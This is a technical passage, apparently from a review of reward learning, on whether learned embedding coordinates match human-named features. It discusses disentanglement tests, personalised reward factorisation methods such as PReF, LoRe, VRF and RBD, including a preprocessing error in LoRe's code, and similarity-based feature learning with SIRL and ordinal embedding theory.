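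Large embeddings cause the opposite error, a high score for coordinates that mix features. In linear mixtures that Joshi and colleagues constructed with more coordinates than features, disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per feature to about 0.80 with ten, although every coordinate was still a mixture. A reward network with 64 coordinates and three human features has about 21 coordinates per feature, so a high disentanglement score would be weak evidence of a match. Joshi and colleagues built their embeddings by formula to rule out training errors, and they have not yet studied how often trained networks have these problems.

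### Changing one feature at a time

All of these scores use correlations in a set of recordings. An intervention test changes one human feature, holds the others fixed, and measures which coordinates change. If a simulated robot speeds up by 1 with the same clearance, only one coordinate would change if speed and clearance were separate, but s + c and s − c both rise by 1, which reveals the mixture.

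Interventions also reveal coordinates that match a feature only in familiar scenes. If a laptop always stands at the table's left edge, a coordinate that measures distance to that edge can seem to measure distance to the laptop. When the laptop is moved and the arm repeats the same path, the distance to the laptop changes but the coordinate does not.

Some features can't change without changing others. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a resistor, where temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage. These four quantities have only two degrees of freedom, so a network that records just temperature and current loses no information, yet the voltage can't change while the other three stay fixed. The same applies to a list of robot features that includes height, horizontal distance and straight-line distance to the laptop. An intervention may therefore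 fail because the list of features is redundant rather than because the embedding is poor.

Interventions on text are less precise. Ideally, one would change a single attribute of a reply and leave everything else intact. Nobody can produce that version, so *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) approximates it with rewrites by a language model. A rewrite that makes a reply more polite will often make it longer too.

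Most such tests on reward models record only the reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a named behaviour to the lower-scoring of two replies, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and rescores both. The evidence is strongest if both scores move in the expected direction. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred reply, then measures how much its lead in reward over the other reply changes and whether the preference flips. These tests show what affects the reward. To test the features, a researcher would also have to record the embedding's coordinates before and after each rewrite.

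Researchers can also adjust a coordinate and see which human features change. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, did this in language models with concepts such as sentiment, voice and tense. Each concept was spread over many learned features, and most features responded to only one concept. Even so, changing one feature often affected several concepts. Researchers therefore can't assume that using a feature to edit behaviour will affect only the concept it responds to.

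### Asking people what a coordinate means

People can examine a coordinate without a list of human features. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), 12 participants labelled the dimensions of an image network. For each dimension, they saw a grid of 30 images, with the highest-scoring in the top row, and gave up to five labels.

A label alone is weak evidence of a match, because people can find a plausible name for many arbitrary groupings. The stronger test is whether someone who knows the label can predict the coordinate's value on new cases. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) describes a survey in which 35 people received each feature's definition and formula and had to calculate its value for unseen data.

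A participant can predict a feature's values fairly accurately even if the feature combines two properties and they have named only one. Suppose a participant sees the paths with the highest speed plus clearance (s + c) and writes "fast". We then show pairs of new paths and ask which has the higher value. If s and c follow independent normal distributions with equal variance, someone who chooses by speed alone and judges it perfectly will be right 75% of the time, well above chance. To detect the mixture, the new cases should include slow paths with a wide clearance and fast paths with a narrow one.

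*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that predicting a feature's value is still a correlational test. A causal test changes the feature inside the network and measures how well the label predicts the effect. The paper treats human judgement as the gold standard and accepts a language model as a substitute only if its judgements correlate strongly with people's.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), participants use the coordinates instead of naming them, adjusting one dimension at a time until the model's output matches a target. With sliders for s + c and s − c, a person would have to move both by the same amount to increase speed without changing clearance. Methods that improved disentanglement on artificial data also made this task easier on real data, which is some reason to take the mathematical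 scores seriously.

If a large set of named features already exists, a regression can suggest labels for the learned dimensions. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) predicts each of 49 learned dimensions from 5,929 human-named features of 496 objects. One dimension depended strongly on "is red", and others on features such as "made of metal". With 12 times as many named features as objects, a regression could easily fit by chance, so the researchers chose the settings by cross-validation and penalised large weights.

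### Repeating the training

A network retrained from a different random starting point, or seed, may learn different coordinates. If it does, the data and training method didn't determine the original ones. Comparing seeds needs no human labels, and researchers have done it most with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an embedding as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 were shared across seeds.

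Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same data from the language model GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature pointing in a similar direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%, but the average hides a split. Many features came back in nearly every run, while a smaller group came back in almost none. (The language model and dictionary size differ from Paulo and Belrose's, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.)

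The unstable features together spanned a similar region of the embedding in every run, so they were not just noise. Each run divided that region along different axes, as a change of basis would. Removing unstable features also damaged the reconstructed embedding much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features.

The cosine threshold of 0.7 is generous. Suppose one run learns perpendicular directions of equal length for speed and clearance, and another learns their sum and difference. Every direction in the second run has a cosine of 0.707 with one in the first, so the runs would count as having learned the same features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses this threshold, but its strictest measure requires a match in both the directions that detect features and the directions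 that reconstruct them.

Learning the same features in repeated training runs doesn't show that they match the features people name either. In the Reacher experiment, the link between joint speed and reward was in the training data, so training with a new seed could easily reproduce the same mistake. Training on data from different scenes or people is a better check. Bobu and colleagues did something similar in their user study, training an embedding on data from nine of the ten participants and testing it on the tenth, though they measured its preference accuracy rather than checking each coordinate.

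### The cost of labels

Probes, MCC, DCI scores and interventions all require knowing the human features in advance and measuring them independently of the embedding. A simulator provides distances and angles directly, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from simulations. For a feature like politeness, or how safe a robot's movement feels, a person has to judge each value. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes DCI scores from 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points. At ten seconds per judgement, labelling that many points for three features would take 125 hours.

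A robot can look for signs of a mismatch without labels. The 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues describes two ways to do this. The robot can track how confidently it can explain a person's input, or it can train several networks and see where they disagree. Both methods have trouble distinguishing a missing feature from noisy or careless answers.

Labels also reflect someone's choice of features. In *SIRL*'s user study, the researchers told participants about two features, the distances to the table and the laptop, and then measured prediction error on those two. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. A low error therefore shows agreement with the researchers' list, but not what participants would have noticed unprompted.

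## One feature basis for many users

An ordinary reward model for a chatbot gives each reply a single score for all users. If one user prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones, training on their pooled choices pushes the scores of the two styles together, which suits neither user. Training a separate model for each user would require too much data from each one. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that a reward model trained only on one simulated user's answers needs more than 500 of them to reach its full accuracy.

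Reward factorization is a compromise that learns a small set of reward features from many users' comparisons, then only a short list of weights for each user. The reward is the same weighted sum as in the robot examples, but hundreds or thousands of people share one feature basis. Researchers often describe the learned features as styles, such as conciseness or formality, but that description needs separate evidence because a basis can predict choices well without containing any feature that people would recognise. Researchers also need evidence that the weights reflect differences between people, because a personalised model can outperform an ordinary one for other reasons.

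### Factoring a table of answers

Imagine a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies, where each cell records which reply the user preferred. If we knew the exact probability behind each answer, the Bradley–Terry model would let us convert it into a difference in reward. A made-up table of such differences might look like this:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
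| User A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| User B | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| User C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two features are enough to explain the table. Suppose the replies in pair 1 differ by 1 in conciseness, those in pair 2 differ by 1 in formality, and those in pair 3 differ by 1 in conciseness and −1 in formality. User A then has weights of (2, 0), user B has (0, 2) and user C has (1, 1). For every user, the third column equals the first minus the second. If a new user has differences of 3 and 1 on the first two pairs, we can predict a difference of 2 on the third without asking. (Mixtures of conciseness and formality would explain the table equally well.)

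Real tables contain only yes-or-no answers, and most of their cells are empty. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore train their system, PReF, in three steps:

1. Singular value decomposition rewrites the table as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern multiplies a list of numbers for users by a list of numbers for pairs. The program keeps the strongest few patterns and uses them as initial user weights and initial feature differences.
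2. A neural network that reads a prompt and a reply learns to reproduce those feature differences, so that it can also compute features for new replies.
3. Training then adjusts the network and all the user weights together to make the recorded answers more probable, with a penalty on large weights.

The first step gives training a sensible starting point. The formula multiplies weights by features, so training from random values can settle on any of many poor solutions. Without the decomposition, accuracy varied much more between training runs.

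For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights are unknown, so learning them is an ordinary logistic regression. Each question is about the pair whose predicted reward difference is most uncertain, given the answers so far. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

The decomposition requires many users to judge the same pairs, which real datasets rarely provide. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations with about 1,500 people from 75 countries, participants didn't share prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o to simulate users. One dataset had 84 simulated users with two traits each, such as preferring concise and humorous replies. Another simulated PRISM participants based on their profiles, with 50 of them judging each pair. On the PRISM data, an automated judge preferred personalised replies to ordinary ones 80.2%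 of the time after ten answers from a user. When the chatbot was instead given instructions that participants had written for it, the rate was 61.9%.

A further test of PReF applied the features learned from the 84 simulated users to 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each volunteer's first 15 choices determined their weights on those features. The volunteers then compared 15 ordinary GPT-4o replies with revised versions selected to suit their weights, and the revised versions won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some volunteers preferred the revised version almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. But a revision that most people like would also win this comparison, so showing volunteers revisions selected for somebody else would have been a stricter test of personalisation.

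### Weights that sum to one

*LoRe* (short for low-rank reward modeling; Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) skips the decomposition, so it doesn't require several people to judge the same pair. It starts with the embedding of an existing reward model, which turns any prompt and reply into 4,096 numbers. It then learns a matrix that converts those numbers into 2 to 50 basis rewards, and fits each user's weights on those rewards at the same time. For a new user, it freezes the matrix and fits only the weights.

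Each user's weights must be zero or more and add up to 1, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards. For example, if the first of two replies scores 2 higher than the second on one basis reward and 1 lower on another, a user with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 favours the first reply by 1.1 and chooses it with a probability of 0.75. Because of this constraint, if some people like long replies and others dislike them, LoRe needs one basis reward for length and another for brevity. With a single basis reward, every user would have the same preferences. Like the requirement of non-negative weights discussed earlier, the constraint also rules out some mixtures of features, but not all.

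Bose and colleagues reported higher accuracy for LoRe than for an ordinary reward model on three datasets. In the first, PersonalLLM, each simulated user's reward is a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the structure LoRe assumes. The second contains 40 paid annotators' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The third is PRISM, where LoRe predicted 71.0% of choices correctly, compared with 62.5% for an ordinary model, although each person had supplied fewer than four training examples on average. LoRe was as accurate for new people as for those it had trained on.

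### Users as distributions

A weight vector estimated from three comparisons is much less reliable than one estimated from 300, but LoRe and PReF use both in the same way. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represent each user by a probability distribution instead of a single point. Their method, VRF, works as follows:

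1. An encoder network converts each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution in a space of 64 dimensions.
2. The program combines these distributions, counting the more certain ones more heavily. If two comparisons have means of 1 and 4 on some dimension and variances of 1 and 2, the combined mean is 2 and the combined variance is 0.67.
3. Each basis reward has its own distribution in the same space. The closer it is to the user's distribution, the more weight that basis reward gets. The weights again add up to 1.
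4. The program moves a prediction towards 50% when the basis rewards with large weights disagree about a pair.

The formula for the last step is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ is the logistic function, μ is the weighted average of the reward differences across the basis, and v is their weighted variance. Suppose a user has equal weights on two basis rewards that favour a reply by 3 and −1. The average is 1 and the variance is 4, so the probability is 0.65. If both favoured the reply by 1, the probability would be 0.73.

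During training, one penalty keeps the basis distributions apart and another keeps users close to them. After training, the encoder computes a new user's weights in a single pass. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead handles scarce data by learning a common starting point for everyone's weights and adjusting it with each user's few answers.

Lee and colleagues also retrained LoRe and an ordinary reward model on the same three datasets. The table shows how many percentage points each personalised method gained over the ordinary model in the same paper.

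| | PersonalLLM (most diverse users) | Reddit summaries | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, as Bose and colleagues reported | +7.4 | +2.8 | +8.5 |
| LoRe, as retrained by Lee and colleagues | −1.4 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| VRF | +4.9 | +2.0 | +1.7 |

The two papers used different language models, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but LoRe's large gain on PRISM disappeared, and VRF's gain there is small. Without the adjustment in step 4, VRF's accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 58.2%, below the ordinary model's 60.1%, so personal weights alone don't account for VRF's advantage.

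VRF's probabilities were better calibrated and slightly more accurate. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On the Reddit summaries, the gap narrowed with 100 training examples per person but widened slightly with 150.

### Where the style names come from

Lee and colleagues describe each basis reward as a distinct preference style, and give the ones learned from PRISM labels such as "Conversational & Natural" and "Empathetic & Principled". To get a label, they found the five users closest to a basis distribution, sampled ten of their comparisons, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what drove the choices. The label therefore summarises what a few similar people chose, not how the basis reward scores replies, so it can't show that the "Conversational & Natural" reward actually favours conversational replies.

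They then gave the labels back to Claude and asked which one best explained each of a user's choices. The paper's charts of users' styles come from this classification. Claude had to pick one of the eight labels every time, so the charts would have looked much the same even if some labels had been poor descriptions.

The labels from Shenfeld and colleagues are somewhat better supported. The researchers gave GPT-4 the replies with the highest and lowest scores on a learned dimension and had it describe the difference. Its descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", and formality and length were among the seven attributes used to create the simulated users. The labelling prompt didn't include those attributes, so the agreement is evidence that PReF recovered some of them. But only some of the labels matched, and the same procedure would also produce labels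 for dimensions that have no simple meaning.

These labels also describe principal components of the features PReF learned, not the features themselves. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which the replies vary most. Rotating the features doesn't change these directions, which removes one source of arbitrariness. But stretching one feature and shrinking its weights to compensate would change them, even though every prediction would stay the same. The components may also reflect how the replies were generated. The researchers had GPT-4o write replies that were, for example, formal and verbose, so formality would be a major source of variation even if few users cared about it.

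### Splitting the weights

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, test whether a user's own weights contribute anything. Their method, RBD, divides the weights into a part that everyone shares and a part for each individual:

r(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ)

Here e(x, y) is the frozen embedding of a prompt and a reply, V is the feature basis matrix, w̄ is the shared list of weights, and δ is one user's deviation from it. Suppose the shared weights are 1 for conciseness and 0.5 for formality. A user who prefers long replies might have a deviation of (−1.5, 0), which gives total weights of −0.5 and 0.5. Unlike LoRe, RBD allows negative weights.

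Training makes the recorded choices more probable while penalising the size of two products, Vw̄ and Vδ. Each penalty has its own setting, so the researchers can restrain Vδ, the individual part, without restraining Vw̄, the shared part. Eldagla and colleagues interpret only Vw̄, which they call the population direction, and V(w̄ + δ), the user's direction, because the columns of V are arbitrary but a change of basis doesn't alter these directions. Each direction is a list of weights on the embedding's 4,096 coordinates.

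Setting every δ to zero turns the system into one reward model for everybody, and the resulting loss of accuracy measures what the individual weights contributed. Comparing users' own directions with those of randomly chosen other users gives a second measure.

Eldagla and colleagues applied RBD to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants in five countries. From Community Alignment they took 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each, about ten times as many as a typical PRISM participant. The pretrained reward model that supplied the embeddings predicted 64.0% of new choices in Community Alignment, and RBD raised this by 3.0 percentage points. Setting every δ to zero changed the accuracy by only −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the whole improvement came from a better reward model shared by all users. On both datasets,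 a user's own direction predicted their choices no better than another user's.

The penalty on individual deviations might have suppressed real differences, so the researchers removed it, but individual weights still didn't help. They also found no benefit among the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250. For 60 users left out of training, the population direction alone predicted 66.6% of choices. Fitting individual weights to five of a new user's comparisons lowered this to 65.4%, and fitting them to 50 lowered it to 66.1%.

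The population direction isn't universal either. One learned from PRISM predicted 59.8% of choices in Community Alignment, less than the pretrained model's 63.6% on that split, while one learned from Community Alignment itself predicted 70.5%. (These figures come from a separate fit, so they differ slightly from those above.)

### A formatting error in LoRe's code

LoRe did worse than the pretrained model on Community Alignment, with an accuracy of about 61%. It reached 99.5% on its training data, which suggests that it had memorised individual comparisons. It nearly matched the pretrained model when it was limited to one basis reward, which gave it less capacity to memorise.

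Before making this comparison, Eldagla and colleagues had to correct two errors in the code that Bose and colleagues had released. One affected the direction that LoRe uses as its starting reference. The code should have loaded the pretrained model's final scoring weights, but it loaded a column from an internal layer.

The other error had a much larger effect. The code stored each preferred reply as plain text and each rejected reply as a Python list, so rejected replies reached the language model with extra brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could identify the rejected reply from its punctuation, without representing anything a person had liked or disliked. Every column of the basis converged on this one formatting feature.

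Held-out accuracy couldn't reveal the problem, because the test pairs had the same extra punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both replies the same way, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, the same as the pretrained model's. Bose and colleagues had published an accuracy of 71.0% on PRISM, so the fall from 98% doesn't measure exactly how much the error affected the published result. In private correspondence, however, they attributed the discrepancy with their reported accuracies to this preprocessing error. Lee and colleagues also found no gain for LoRe on PRISM when they retrained it with a different language model.

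### Planted preferences

A failure to find individual preferences could mean that the method can't detect them. Eldagla and colleagues checked this by inventing 60 users, each of whom liked a few of ten concepts and disliked a few others. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,200 replies to real prompts, and every user judged the same replies. If each user had judged replies written for them alone, a single shared direction could have predicted the winners by recognising text written to suit its reader.

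On one split of the data, accuracy on prompts outside the training set was as follows:

| What predicts the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 48.0% |
| One direction fitted to everyone | 52.2% |
| The user's own fitted direction | 91.1% |
| The user's true direction | 100% |

Averaged over four runs, users' own directions were 40 percentage points more accurate than other users' directions, whereas the difference was about zero on the real datasets. RBD can therefore detect individual preferences, at least when they are this strong.

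However, the task was easier than the ten concepts suggest. RBD reached 89.0% with a single basis feature, which can have a positive weight for some users and a negative weight for others, so much of the planted disagreement must have been along a single dimension. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so, as expected, it was at chance (50.9%) with one basis reward and reached 88.8% with two. RBD was also better at predicting choices than at identifying users. In a harder test that varied how much the users differed, only about half of the fitted directions were closer to the user's own true direction than to any other user's.

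A second control used the real PRISM embeddings. The researchers picked a direction, removed any existing preference along it, and planted opposite preferences along it in two groups of users. With no planted preference, accuracy was 53.9%. When they added a shift half as large as the typical difference between two replies' embeddings, accuracy rose to about 83% with only 15 comparisons per user. So the small amount of data per person in PRISM doesn't by itself explain the absence of a gain.

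But this planted preference was very strong. If the difference between two embeddings were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its typical size in any one direction would be 1/64 of its total length, or about 0.016. The planted shift was 0.5, roughly 30 times as much. Real embeddings aren't spread evenly, but a person's taste for formality would probably still be far weaker than the planted shift. The only other strength tested was eight times larger. A control with progressively weaker preferences would show how small an individual difference RBD could detect from 15 comparisons.

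Eldagla and colleagues say their results don't rule out individual preferences that are weaker or that the embedding encodes differently. They tested two datasets and one language model, and the embedding may be part of the problem. It comes from a reward model trained to give a response the same score for every user, and that training doesn't reward preserving information about where people differ. Lee and colleagues trained the whole language model along with the basis, which may explain why VRF gained 1.7 points on PRISM. But they didn't compare users' own weights with other users' weights, so the gain could also come from a better shared reward.

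The datasets may also obscure individual preferences. When people in PRISM judge replies to different prompts, it is hard to tell whether someone prefers short replies or tends to ask questions that need only short answers. Having more users judge the same pairs would help, as Shenfeld and colleagues also argue.

### Naming the population direction

Since the population direction accounted for all of RBD's improvement, Eldagla and colleagues asked whether it matched any concept people can name. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of replies that differed in one concept, such as a confident and a hesitant answer. They computed a direction for each of 11 concepts from the replies' average embeddings, as Fein and colleagues had done for padding, and measured its cosine with the population direction. They also measured the cosines of 10,000 random directions with the population direction to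 set a chance threshold.

The population direction passed the threshold on 7 of the 11 concepts. The strongest match was confidence, with a cosine of only 0.077, which means confidence accounts for about 0.6% of the direction's squared length. Even a cosine of 0.04 passes the threshold, because random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have cosines very close to zero. The seven matches also aren't independent. By the researchers' measure, the 11 concept directions contain only about 3.5 distinct ones, and those for safety and values are almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98.

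Part of the match came from the pretrained reward model, whose scoring direction has much larger cosines with the same concepts, up to 0.49. After the researchers removed the component along that direction, five concepts still passed: confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity and formatting. Length doesn't explain the population's choices, because picking the reply with more words predicted only 50.8% of them.

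The concept directions also depend on which language model writes the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical prompts for six concepts and compared the results.

| Concept | Cosine with the population direction | Cosine between the two models' directions |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.76 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.78 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.83 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.93 |
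| Creativity | −0.022 | 0.95 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.25 |

Directions from the two models' examples had a mean agreement of only 0.67, or 0.85 without repetition. Two halves of the same model's examples gave directions with a cosine of about 0.95, so the low agreement can't be due to too few examples. For repetition, the two models' directions were about 104 degrees apart, slightly past perpendicular, even though both sets of examples looked correct to the researchers. Examples from one model could therefore suggest that people dislike repetition, while examples from the other suggest that they like it. With the second model's examples, diversity no longer passed the chance threshold. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the examples, or averaging the directions from several models.

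The population direction has a similar problem. When the researchers fitted it to two separate halves of the users, the two directions had a cosine of only 0.37. Yet their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted choices almost equally well. This can happen when replies vary a lot along some coordinates of the embedding and very little along others. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. The directions (1, 5) and (1, −5) are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.92, but their scores have a correlation of 0.995.

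A cosine with "confidence" can therefore depend heavily on coordinates that hardly affect any real choice. The same caution applies to the claim that the population direction differs from the pretrained model's scoring direction. Their cosine on Community Alignment was 0.05, but their scores had a correlation of 0.75. Comparing the scores that two directions give to real replies better shows whether they reward the same things, because coordinates that barely vary have little effect on the comparison.

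## Learning features from similarity judgements

Learning a reward from preference comparisons alone requires inferring both which features matter and how much a person cares about each. An alternative is to learn the features first, by asking people which behaviours are alike, and then use preferences only to learn the reward.

Similarity judgements can reveal features that can't be learned from preferences. An owner with a waterproof laptop doesn't care how close the cup gets to it, so their preferences don't reveal that distance as a feature. But they can still see that a path over the laptop differs from one along the far edge of the table. One person's preferences can also change from day to day because they weight the same features differently. *SIRL* (Bobu et al.) describes someone who wants a robot to carry a favourite mug close to the table in case it slips, but high above the table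 when steam from a hot meal makes it hard for the robot to see.

### The triplet loss

Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL) relies on similarity queries, in which a person sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. Bobu and colleagues chose this format because people are better at judging relative similarity than at saying whether two things are similar or scoring how similar they are.

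Suppose the person picks trajectories P and Q, which leaves N as the odd one out. A network φ turns each trajectory into a point, and d(P, Q) = ‖φ(P) − φ(Q)‖² is the squared distance between two of these points. Training minimises the triplet loss:

loss = max(d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α, 0) + max(d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α, 0)

The loss is zero if P and Q are closer to each other than either is to N, by at least a margin α.

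For example, P and Q might both keep a cup upright while passing on opposite sides of the table, and N might follow the same path as P with the cup tilted. An untrained network could place P at (0, 0) and N close by at (0, 1), because their arm positions are similar, and Q at (2, 0). The squared distances are 4 for P and Q, 1 for P and N, and 5 for Q and N. With a margin of 1, the two terms are 4 − 1 + 1 = 4 and 4 − 5 + 1 = 0, so the loss is 4. Training pulls P and Q together and pushes N away. If P, Q and N end up at (0.5, 0), (1.5, 0) and (0.5, 2), the squared distances are 1, 4 and 5, and the loss is 0.

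This is a form of contrastive learning, which researchers also use to train image networks without human labels. There, a programmer sets the rule for what counts as similar, for example by treating two altered copies of a photograph as a matching pair, whereas SIRL uses a person's similarity judgements.

After training the embedding on many such answers, the program freezes it. For each new user, the program trains a small reward network on top of the embedding, using ordinary preference comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model.

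### SIRL in simulation

Bobu and colleagues tested SIRL with a simulated person in two environments, each with four true features. GridRobot is a 5-by-5 grid with two obstacles and a laptop. Each trajectory is nine positions and a final angle, or 19 numbers, and the features are the distances to the three objects and the size of the angle. JacoRobot is a tabletop robot arm whose trajectories each contain 2,037 numbers. Its features are the hand's height above the table, how upright the hand is, its horizontal distance from a laptop, and its distance from a person, which counts as shorter in front of the person than to the side.

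The simulated person answered similarity queries by picking the two trajectories with the closest feature values. SIRL's embedding learned from between 100 and 1,000 of these answers. The researchers compared it with four kinds of embedding:

- one trained on the same number of preference comparisons from a single simulated person who weighted all features equally
- one trained on that number of comparisons divided among 10 or 50 simulated people with different preferences
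- a variational autoencoder trained on trajectories without any human answers
- an untrained network with random weights

With 1,000 queries, SIRL had the lowest feature prediction error in both environments, and rewards built on its embedding were the most accurate at predicting the preferences of 20 test users. In GridRobot, 100 queries were enough for good predictions. In JacoRobot, SIRL did no better than chance with 100 queries and needed several hundred to overtake the other methods. Training the network as an autoencoder first helped in GridRobot but hurt in JacoRobot, where the autoencoder alone did badly. Bobu and colleagues suspect that learning to reconstruct the input is a poor way to find useful features when the input has thousands of correlated numbers.

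More surprisingly, the random embedding often led to better predictions than embeddings trained on preferences. The researchers let later training adjust every embedding except SIRL's, which worked better frozen, so the random embedding didn't stay random. Learning a new user's reward from scratch therefore often worked better than starting from features learned from other people's preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those features did worse because they reflected correlations in the training data.

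The simulated person made these tests favourable to SIRL. Its similarity answers contained no mistakes and were always based on all four features the researchers later tested for, and on nothing else.

### Ten people and two features

Real people were harder to learn from. Bobu and colleagues recruited ten participants aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, for a version of JacoRobot with two features, the distances to the table and to the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers trained one shared embedding on all 1,000 answers. Each participant then answered 100 preference comparisons based on an assigned scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that meant the robot should stay high above the table.

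The shared embedding predicted the two features about twice as well as a random embedding did. It also led to more accurate predictions of the participants' preferences, including those of a participant whose similarity answers the researchers had left out. However, the gains in accuracy (p = 0.025 for all participants and 0.043 for those left out) were much smaller than in simulation. The study didn't include an embedding trained on real people's preferences, so it doesn't show whether similarity queries are a better use of people's time.

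Participants found some queries difficult. The interface showed a three-dimensional scene on a flat screen, and some people judged the same trajectories differently from different viewpoints. Some also struggled to trade off the two features. If one pair of paths matches in height and another in distance to the laptop, the person has to decide which feature matters more, which is close to stating a preference. Similarity answers may therefore depend on preferences more than the method assumes. More recent work, such as *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, avoids this trade-off by letting people describe the relevant feature in words.

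The embedding may also have merged the two features. Six participants had scenarios that involved both, such as staying far from the table and close to the laptop, and SIRL predicted their preferences slightly better than those of the whole group. To explain this, the embedding would have to represent some combination of the two distances more precisely than it represented each one. A simple change of basis wouldn't be enough, because the reward network could undo it. This evidence is weak because it comes from six people and the researchers didn't examine individual coordinates.

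### What similarity answers determine

Even perfect similarity answers don't determine the features uniquely. If we rotate P, Q and N from the earlier example by any angle around the origin, the squared distances are still 1, 4 and 5. The triplet loss depends only on distances, so it is the same for the original and rotated coordinates.

Mathematicians have worked out how much freedom remains in the ideal case. The problem of placing objects in a space from comparisons of their distances is known as ordinal embedding. Kleindessner and von Luxburg proved in 2014 that, with enough objects, comparisons between any two distances determine the positions almost completely. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, extended the result to triple comparisons, which ask whether object i is closer to object j or to object k. The theorem has four conditions:

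1. The objects are points in a space with d dimensions, and the answers correctly reflect the ordinary straight-line distances between them.
2. As the number of objects grows, they fill a bounded, connected, open region ever more densely.
3. The answers to all triple comparisons are available.
4. The learned embedding also has d dimensions and agrees with every answer.

The learned positions then approach λRx + b, where x is an object's true position, R is a rotation or reflection, λ is a change of scale, and b is a shift. Comparisons of distances cannot determine R, λ or b, because none of these changes affects which of two distances is larger.

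The theorem describes what happens as the number of objects grows, because comparisons among only a few objects determine their positions much less precisely. If three points lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, we could move the middle one anywhere between 0 and 1.5 without changing any answer. Arias-Castro also shows that we don't need every comparison. If we choose them well, their number only has to grow slightly faster than the number of objects.

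SIRL doesn't meet these conditions. It uses at most 1,000 randomly chosen queries, and in GridRobot the embedding has six coordinates for four features. Each answer also settles only two of the three comparisons in a triplet. If P and Q are the similar pair, we know P is closer to Q than to N, and Q is closer to P than to N, but not whether N is closer to P or to Q. The theorem shows what richer data could achieve, but even then the embedding could be rotated without changing the answers.

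Similarity answers still rule out many of the mixtures that preferences allow. Suppose people judge similarity by speed s and clearance c, weighted equally. Compared with a reference path, path A has 1 unit more speed and 1.1 units more clearance, and path B has 1 unit more speed and 1 unit less clearance. Their squared distances from the reference path are 2.21 and 2, so B is more similar to it. With the features s − 0.5c and c, the squared distances would be 1.41 and 3.25, which would make A more similar. Similarity answers can therefore rule out this pair of features, which preferences couldn't. But the features s + c and s − c would give the same similarity answers as s and c, because they are a rotated and rescaled version of s and c with one axis reversed.

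For 64 features, a general change of basis has 4,096 free parameters, while a rotation has 2,016. Rotations also preserve the angles between users' weights, so an analyst can compare users without first finding the right axes. However, those angles depend on how strongly each feature affects people's sense of similarity. For example, suppose two users have weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) on speed s and clearance c. The cosine between their weights is 0. If people count differences in clearance twice as much as differences in speed, the features become s and 2c, the weights become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and the cosine rises to 0.6.

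The points can still be rotated freely under a different measure of similarity. Coda and Arias-Castro (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling*, study points on a sphere and measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between them. With the scale and centre fixed in advance, complete triplet data determine the points in the limit except for rotations and reflections, so the axes remain undetermined.

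### Dimensions of everyday objects

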